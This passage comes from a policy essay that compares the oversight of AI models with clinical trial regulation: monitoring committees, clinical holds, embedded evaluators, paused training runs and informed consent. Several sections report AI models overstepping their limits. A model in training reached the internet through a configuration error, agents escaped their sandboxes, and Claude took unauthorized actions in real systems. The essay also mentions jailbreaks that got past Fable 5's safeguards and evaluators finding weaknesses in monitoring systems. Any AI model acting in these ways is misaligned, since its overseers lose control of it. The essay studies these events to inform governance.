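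Hill doesn't specify what an entry would contain or who would run the register. A useful entry would name the exact version of the model, the tests, the older model it must match, the number of runs and the result that would block release. An entry for GPT-6.2 Astra could have stated before testing how much worse than GPT-6 Astra the model was allowed to be at reporting obstacles. For the GPT-4o update, a register would have let outsiders notice before release that no test for flattery was planned, though it could not have supplied one.

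Developers could fairly object that future models might learn the answers to published test questions in training, and that details of safeguard tests could help attackers. A developer could instead deposit the plan privately and publish it after release. ClinicalTrials.gov already allows something similar for medical devices that the FDA has not yet approved.

Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Medical trial registration took hold largely because researchers need journals to publish their trials, and journals could refuse unregistered ones. AI developers publish their own system cards, so a register would need some other source of pressure, such as a legal duty to register or large customers who refuse to buy unregistered models.

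## Independent monitoring while testing runs

A stopping rule is only useful if somebody checks the results while the trial is still running. The sponsor is a poor choice because it has a financial interest in the outcome. Its staff might also recruit or treat patients differently if they knew which treatment was doing better. Sponsors of large trials, especially trials in which patients may die, therefore often appoint a data monitoring committee. The committee is independent of the sponsor, sees the results as they accumulate, and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

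### How a data monitoring committee works

The committee works under a charter. According to *Tranexamic acid by the intramuscular or intravenous route*, the plan for a trial of a drug that may prevent heavy bleeding after childbirth, the charter lists the members, the schedule and format of their meetings, how they will receive the data, and the rules for stopping the trial.

A monitoring committee can be very small. The one for *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics in patients with a viral infection, consists of two doctors and a statistician. All three work at other hospitals or departments and had no part in designing the study. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, members should have no significant financial, intellectual or personal conflicts of interest, because ideally only they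 see the unblinded results, which show how each treatment group is doing.

A statistician who doesn't make decisions about the trial usually prepares those results. Meetings have two parts. In *Study protocol for an adaptive, multi-arm, multi-stage (MAMS) randomised controlled trial*, which covers a trial of short psychological treatments, the research team attends an open session on recruitment, dropouts, data quality and unwanted events. In the closed session, only the independent members and the unblinded statistician see the data comparing the groups. Even there, the report labels the groups A and B, and the statistician sends the key separately.

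The committee then recommends whether to continue or stop the trial. In ATHENIAN, it meets after 40, 100 and 200 patients have finished the trial. It can advise stopping because of a safety concern, because the difference between the groups has passed a limit set in the charter, or because too few patients are joining. The researchers who run the trial hear only the recommendation, not the results behind it. The committee recommended continuing after each of its first two meetings.

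A data monitoring committee advises the sponsor but can't stop a trial itself. But a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have to defend its decision to the ethics review board and the regulator, so it has a strong reason to follow the advice.

### Why repeated looks need a rule

Even if a drug does nothing, the patients who take it will do slightly better or worse than those on a placebo by chance. Statisticians measure the difference in standard errors, the typical size of a chance difference. A drug with no effect produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so researchers usually treat a difference that large as a real effect.

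That 5% applies to a single test. A committee that tests the data five times has five chances of a false alarm. If the tests were unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But each test includes the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree and the actual chance is about 14%.

In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published limits that bring the total chance of a false positive across repeated looks at the data back to 5%. For five evenly spaced looks, the limit at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors.

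| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, with a limit of 1.96 every time | O'Brien and Fleming's limit, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.23 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.63 |
| 4 | 13% | 2.28 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.04 |

In a trial with two equal groups and 500 expected deaths in total, O'Brien and Fleming's limits require a gap of about 46 deaths between the groups at every look. After the first 100 deaths, that is a split of 73 to 27, which almost never happens by chance. After all 500, a split of 273 to 227 is enough. The final limit is barely stricter than the ordinary 1.96, so looking early makes it only slightly harder to show a difference at the end.

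A developer that checks an AI preview every day also risks false alarms. Suppose it compares a new model's error rate with the old model's on each of 20 days, using all the data so far and the usual 5% significance threshold. If the two models have the same true error rate, it has about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who see enough false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

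### A trial stopped for harm

A monitoring committee found that drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors also led to more deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the trial, called the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in 1987. For each patient, researchers first looked for a drug that suppressed the extra beats. They then gave the patient either that drug or a placebo, without telling the patient or the doctor which.

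Because the drugs were already in common use, the researchers expected them to help or, at worst, make no difference. They planned a one-sided test, for benefit only. The trial's monitoring board also set a limit for harm, and in April 1989 it recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the first published results, after an average of ten months, 33 of 730 patients taking these two drugs had died from a disturbed heart rhythm or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on a placebo.

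If the drugs had made no difference, each of the 42 heart rhythm events would have been equally likely to occur in either group. A split of 33 to nine is about 3.7 standard errors from an even one ((33 − 9)/√42). That exceeds O'Brien and Fleming's limit for a second look at the data but not for a first. Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because patients have little reason to keep taking a drug that looks dangerous.

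The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991. Researchers then found that 17 of 665 patients had died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with three of 660 who had not taken it.

A doctor who lost one patient would probably have blamed the disease, but the board had everyone's results and a comparison group. Similarly, a company trying a new AI model in a preview may see one strange failure without knowing that 30 other companies have had the same one.

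### Oversight by boards, auditors and governments

Inside an AI company, the nearest equivalent to a monitoring committee is a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, together with the board committee that oversees the result. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not profit, when they make decisions about safety. This is a real constraint, but the directors, unlike members of a drug trial's monitoring committee, still answer for the company's success in everything else.

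The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, adds outside assessment to the companies' own monitoring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the external assessor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

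The last two layers resemble the arrangement in a clinical trial, where independent reviewers report to people who can act on their advice. But the accord is voluntary, and it has no common auditor or test method. The companies have promised to meet regularly to work out standards.

Government institutes also do some testing. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department unit, and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version, finding two previously unknown security flaws. This work was useful, but it was closer to an inspection than to the job of a monitoring committee, which follows a trial's results until the trial ends.

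These arrangements still depend on the developer's consent. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, describes the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order as a continuation of the promises the Biden administration obtained from developers in 2023.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, dates the first case to March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

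The second assessment followed the breach at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to give much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that these agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

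METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October. Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't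 see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted information.

METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and the same publication rights as METR, but not its employee-like access.

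On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce is judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and is helping OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs. The terms in the table come mainly from CNA, Mother Jones and thezvi, who quotes the companies' announcements at length.

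| Evaluator | Team | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not findings because they are unfavourable |
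| METR at OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | Versions of the model from one training run, with its records | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not specified | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, approved researchers | Findings, after redactions, but none about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | General lessons; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

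OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of the company's monitoring systems. It would follow a three-week exercise that METR and Redwood Research reported on in October, in which two people found several new weaknesses in the systems.

### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quickly pointed out that the November terms offered much less. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts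 Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

This matters because employees can point evaluators to problems they wouldn't know to look for. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

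The strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He said Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI now wanted to abandon the promise quietly. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, and Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing the company over copyright. But Apollo published its own restrictions, so the main complaints don't depend on their word. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which seems a more serious gap than the lack of Slack access.

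OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects its relationships with assessors to deepen, and says that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. OpenAI is partly right, because the field has no settled rules. But Anthropic had agreed to much broader terms with METR a month earlier, and critics had already published a minimum standard.

That minimum appeared on 18 September in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for evaluators who are independent of the company, have no other significant business with it, and keep full editorial control. Companies should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them disagree openly. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and speak directly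 to the board. Companies could request redactions only for specific reasons, such as security or privacy, through a time-limited process. Evaluators should also be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, and have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, including private conversations with employees.

Some of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in better terms, though they don't always get them. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted an agreement that keeps its results on internal models from the public.

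OpenAI's agreements do well on the second condition, since four organisations are examining different risks, but they fall short on access. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. thezvi thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

### How evaluators differ from a monitoring committee

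In a drug trial, the monitoring committee knows more about the interim results than the sponsor does, and the sponsor can't hide a bad result from it without tampering with the data. Evaluators embedded at AI developers know less than the developer, even at Anthropic, and OpenAI largely decides what its evaluators see. A developer could leave an awkward training run outside the evaluators' agreed scope without breaking any rule.

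AI reviewers and clinical trial monitoring committees differ less in independence than they appear to. Experts quoted by CNA worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, but drug sponsors usually choose their committees too, and pay them. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it model access and free usage. It also had about $71 million in new funding commitments by August. But it depends on continued access, so a developer it embarrasses could decline to invite it back, whereas a doctor dropped from a monitoring committee would still have a hospital job.

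Staffing is a harder problem. A committee of three can oversee ATHENIAN because a statistician reduces the trial to a few comparisons. METR's six people at Anthropic have to work through risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up. He contrasted them with the resident teams that examine large banks. He may be right about a full audit, but one person found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, so a small team can still be useful.

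METR's presence at Anthropic is more continuous than that of a trial's monitoring committee, which may meet only every six months. But a trial's charter ties the committee's meetings to the patients' progress. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because AI abilities change quickly. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews, with further investigations after serious incidents. Without such a schedule, outside findings can arrive late. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

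None of the published terms gives evaluators a formal duty to advise stopping. Evaluators can report that a model behaves badly or that a monitor misses attacks, but nobody has asked them whether the training run or the release should go ahead. The closest proposal comes from Charnock and colleagues, who want developers to make a senior employee formally responsible for responding to findings, and to send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts. Later, evaluators could take the worst unresolved concerns to a government agency.

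OpenAI's initial assessments focus on models in training and internal use, which leaves the monitoring of limited previews largely to the company. A developer could go further and charter an outside committee for each preview. The committee would receive the same incident records as the developer on fixed dates, compare them with a limit for harm, and advise the board whether to continue, change or stop the preview. The developer would have to say publicly whether it followed the advice.

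## Clinical holds, paused training and withdrawn models

A monitoring committee can advise a sponsor to stop a trial, but the FDA can order the trial stopped by imposing a clinical hold. In 2026, AI developers paused several of their own training runs, and a US government order took a released model offline. None of these stops followed a procedure like the one for drugs.

### The rule behind a clinical hold

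Section 312.42 of the FDA's regulations lists the grounds for a hold. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives five for a Phase I trial:

- Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The researchers are not qualified.
- The sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug is misleading or seriously incomplete.
- The sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risks.
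- A trial for a life-threatening disease shuts out men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

The FDA can also place a Phase II or III trial on hold if its design clearly cannot meet its aims, since the trial would expose people to risk without answering the research question.

A full hold stops every trial under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some trials or part of one, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). Under a partial hold, the FDA might let enrolled patients keep taking a drug but bar new patients from joining. Holds affect a small share of trials, but Pink Sheet counted 360 full holds in the 2017 fiscal year.

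Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The sponsor responds in writing to every problem the FDA lists, and the FDA then has 30 days to answer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) requires the agency to give reasons whether it keeps or lifts the hold. The FDA can also replace a full hold with a partial one, and a sponsor that disagrees can ask it to reconsider.

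If the agency misses its deadline, a new trial can begin, but a trial put on hold over a specific concern cannot restart until the agency explicitly permits it.

A 2022 case shows how clinical holds ordinarily proceed. That June, the FDA halted the American part of a Phase II trial of vesleteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle. A participant's blood magnesium had fallen dangerously low. BioSpace's *FDA Lifts Hold on Sarepta’s DMD Trial Following Protocol Adjustments* reports that the agency lifted the hold after the sponsor, Sarepta Therapeutics, agreed to monitor patients' urine more closely. The hold lasted about three months, and the added monitoring addressed the harm that had caused it.

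### Other ways to stop a drug

A sponsor can end its own trial for any reason, including a shortage of money. If it concludes that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected trials within five working days and inform the FDA, the ethics review boards and the researchers. The FDA can also terminate an IND, which ends all trials under it and requires the sponsor to recall or otherwise deal with unused supplies. The agency normally has to propose termination first and let the sponsor respond.

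Withdrawing a drug already on sale is harder. The FDA normally has to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, which can take years. In October 2020 it proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit, but it did not withdraw the drug until April 2023. The US health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug is an imminent hazard, but has used that power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The FDA therefore often asks companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily.

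### Sarepta's gene therapies in July 2025

Sarepta also makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne given as a single infusion. The FDA had fully approved it for patients who could walk. For those who couldn't, it had given an accelerated approval, which depends on a later trial confirming the benefit. By June 2025, two boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta stopped shipments for that group.

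A 51-year-old man then died of liver failure in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. Sarepta reported the death to the FDA on 3 July. All three patients had received products that use the same type of virus to carry a gene into the body.

On 18 July, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold because participants faced "an unreasonable and significant risk", the first ground for a hold listed in the rule. A hold applies to trials, so the agency couldn't use one to stop sales of Elevidys. It asked Sarepta to halt all shipments voluntarily, and the company refused.

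Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) argued that there was no new safety information about patients who could walk, and that the trial therapy was for another disease and had a different dose and manufacturing process. Sarepta said the choice belonged to patients, families and doctors, and complained that it had first heard of the request from the media.

Three days later, Sarepta (2025) agreed to pause all American shipments from the close of business on 22 July. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, called the decision painful but said the company had to keep a productive relationship with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell describe this incentive, which here led the company to comply with a mere request.

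On 28 July, the FDA recommended resuming shipments of Elevidys for patients who could walk, after concluding that the drug did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* noted that the agency did not address the three deaths that prompted its original request, and suggested that opposition from patients had played a part. But all three of those patients could not walk, so the published evidence supports the partial resumption better than it supported the complete stop.

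In November, the FDA added its most prominent type of warning to Elevidys, removed the approval for patients who couldn't walk, and required a safety study of about 200 patients. The same month, it let Sarepta go back to testing the drug in a new trial group of patients who couldn't walk, this time with stronger drugs to suppress the immune system.

The limb-girdle hold initially changed little, because Sarepta had already paused most of those programmes on 16 July as part of a restructuring, according to Global Genes, a rare-disease organisation. Sarepta could have ended its own pause at any time, but after 18 July it needed the FDA's permission to resume.

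### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government put both models under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

The law firm Steptoe explained that, under these controls, a company needs a federal licence to give a controlled product to a foreign national abroad, and that giving a foreign national access inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

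Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly taken the concern to senior officials himself. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning is harder to dismiss as an attack by a competitor, though Amazon also builds its own models. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration's action. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable". In an open letter, security experts led by Alex Stamos argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

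Anthropic's finding that weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities supports the critics on this flaw. The company also said the government had at first given it only verbal evidence. Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with officials and Amazon, and worked with the government on a new classifier to block the reported technique.

On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

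| | Clinical hold | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | On a published list | National security; no published list of safeguard failures that justify a shutdown |
| What it restricts | Named trials | Access by foreign nationals |
| Evidence | Written explanation within 30 days | Verbal at first, according to Anthropic; joint review later |
| Right of reply | Written response, answer within 30 days, appeal | Negotiation, with no published timetable |
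| Condition for lifting | Sponsor resolves the listed problems | None published in advance |
| Existing users | Come off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their safety | All lost access |

The government's speed was not unusual by medical standards. The FDA can also act by telephone, and 19 days after imposing a hold it would still have had time to send its written reasons. A bigger difference is that Anthropic and other developers had no published standard for which kind of safeguard failure would lead to a shutdown. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so if every bypass were grounds for removal, every model could be removed.

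Anthropic also had less legal protection than a drug sponsor, because the main export-control statute exempts most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's method would probably score low on the first measure. A scale like this could become the missing list of grounds, but the companies writing it would also be subject to it, so the government would need to set or check the cut-off.

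When the controls ended, Anthropic committed to giving government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its fixes for testing, dedicate staff and computing power to joint security research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry.

These commitments go well beyond the flaw that Amazon found. Anthropic's publications don't establish whether the government required them. The settlement also affected customers, because the new classifier refuses more requests. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they were right, it's unclear how much risk the shutdown prevented.

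### When developers pause their own training

After the breach at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then decided job by job what could restart.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller runs and tests continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned run would wait until the company had more evidence that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked. That run restarted on 28 August under stricter security requirements that OpenAI had set itself.

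Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period. Clinical holds work in much the same way, since they have no set length. But Axios noted that nothing guaranteed that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time.

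The second pause covered more of OpenAI's work. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

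OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that frontier training would have no internet access until OpenAI considered its safeguards adequate. This resembles moving from a full hold to a partial one, because the work restarts with a restriction aimed at the known danger.

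OpenAI's evidence for restarting was mixed. Its agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them some form of internet access. After the repairs, the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route may still exist, and a more capable model might find it.

The timing also limited outside scrutiny, because OpenAI didn't explain the restart publicly until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before that explanation, METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The FDA doesn't publish every hold either, but its reviewers see the sponsor's response before patients receive the drug again.

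Anthropic paused some testing and training after its models got into real computer systems without permission. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most training had restarted by the end of August, but some environments were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title.

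Pausing particular environments is sensible, because a fault in one doesn't make all training dangerous. Partial clinical holds rest on the same reasoning. But Anthropic itself decided which environments were risky, what the review should cover and when each environment could restart.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each set their own conditions for restarting. A drug sponsor that voluntarily pauses a trial does the same, but the FDA can impose a hold on top of that pause, as it did with Sarepta's limb-girdle trials. No American regulator had an equivalent power over AI training in 2026. When OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

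### Stopping a product that people already use

Stopping a product does more damage when people depend on it. Under a clinical hold, patients normally come off the drug, but the FDA can let them continue if that is safer. Suddenly stopping some drugs can cause harm, and a patient who has responded to an experimental drug may have no good alternative.

A sudden shutdown can also harm a company that builds software around an AI model. Steptoe warned its readers against relying on a single tool for critical work. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was shut down, and Anthropic's older models were still available, so customers could go back to them. A shutdown after a year would have done much more damage.

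A developer can limit that damage by refusing new customers while existing ones keep access, much as a partial hold can stop a trial from enrolling new patients while current ones continue treatment. This works better for a model that makes ordinary mistakes than for one that attackers might misuse, since existing customers may include attackers.

Developers that run models on their own servers have options that drug companies lack. They can block one kind of request for everybody or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering, without collecting anything from customers. But a quick change can break customers' software, so notice and a working replacement matter unless the danger is immediate.

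Almost 1,000 patients had received Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys by July 2025, and halting shipments could not remove it from their bodies. Doctors could still monitor recently treated patients for liver damage. Developers of open-weight models can't recall downloaded copies either, and they have no comparable list of who holds them. Stopping the official download would therefore protect people much less than a halt before release.

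### The European Union's powers over released models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, gain access to a model and test it. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it can hold a structured discussion with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

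A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the request much stronger than the FDA's appeal to Sarepta over Elevidys, which carried no automatic penalty.

The Act also gives developers procedural rights similar to those in a clinical hold. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act sooner, but it must then let the company respond as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Unlike the FDA, the Commission has no fixed 30-day deadline for answering a company that says it has solved the problem.

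The Commission's powers are closer to withdrawing an approved drug than to placing a hold on a trial, because they concern models on the European market. The Commission could not normally stop a developer in California from training a model or giving it to staff there. It also couldn't recover open weights that people had already downloaded.

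## Whether early users are research subjects owed informed consent

Regulators and monitoring committees protect people in a trial by making decisions for them, but informed consent lets people decide for themselves whether to join, after hearing about the study's purpose and risks. AI developers generally don't ask early users for this kind of consent. Whether they should is partly a legal question, which US rules answer fairly clearly, and partly a moral one.

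### What US law counts as research

The main US rules for research on people are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*). It doesn't define "generalizable", but the word usually means that the findings apply beyond the people or product studied.

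A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Manipulating someone's environment for research counts as intervening, and that probably includes changing what they see on a screen.

The Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. When the agencies revised it, they decided not to extend it to clinical trials without federal funding (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 2017). Some states go further. Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it.

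Drug companies fund their own trials too, but a separate FDA rule still requires them to get consent. According to Marshall University's guidance for researchers, any experiment that involves a test article, such as an unapproved drug, and one or more human subjects counts as research under FDA rules. This applies regardless of who funds the experiment or why the company runs it. No US agency has an equivalent rule for general-purpose AI models.

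The Common Rule would treat the main ways of learning from early AI users differently. An unannounced comparison of two model versions, such as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update, is a systematic investigation that changes what users see. But the developer wants to know which version to ship, so it can say it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge. If it designed the same test to find out how flattery affects people's decisions, the test would be research. Even then, the rule would not bind a developer that used only its own money.

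An opt-in preview usually falls outside the definition of research for the same reason. OpenAI wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether that model's safeguards worked, which is knowledge about one product. Publishing the failure counts wouldn't necessarily turn a preview into research. The federal office that oversees the rule advises hospitals that an intention to publish doesn't by itself make a quality-improvement project research.

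A published study of users' conversations is the most likely of these to count as human subjects research, but it may not require consent. The Common Rule exempts research on existing records if researchers store the information in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, and don't contact the people or try to re-identify them. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being. One included an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, which is the kind of work this exemption can cover. For the other, researchers recruited about 1,000 volunteers, assigned them to different versions of the chatbot for 28 days, and obtained ethical approval and consent.

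People may object to research even if it is exempt. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a British team that retracted a paper after complaints from the community it had studied, although the team said it had ethical approval.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between friends online. For some users it hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others some of those that contained negative words. Each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user. For comparison groups, Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random.

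The effects were tiny. When Facebook hid positive posts, people's own updates contained about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Software counted the words, so the researchers read no posts.

In June 2014, Facebook's Adam Kramer and two co-authors with ties to Cornell University published the results of an experiment on Facebook users' emotions in *PNAS*. They wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. In KevinMD (2014), Winston Chiong objected that consent under the Common Rule has to cover the purpose, duration, risks and benefits of the research.

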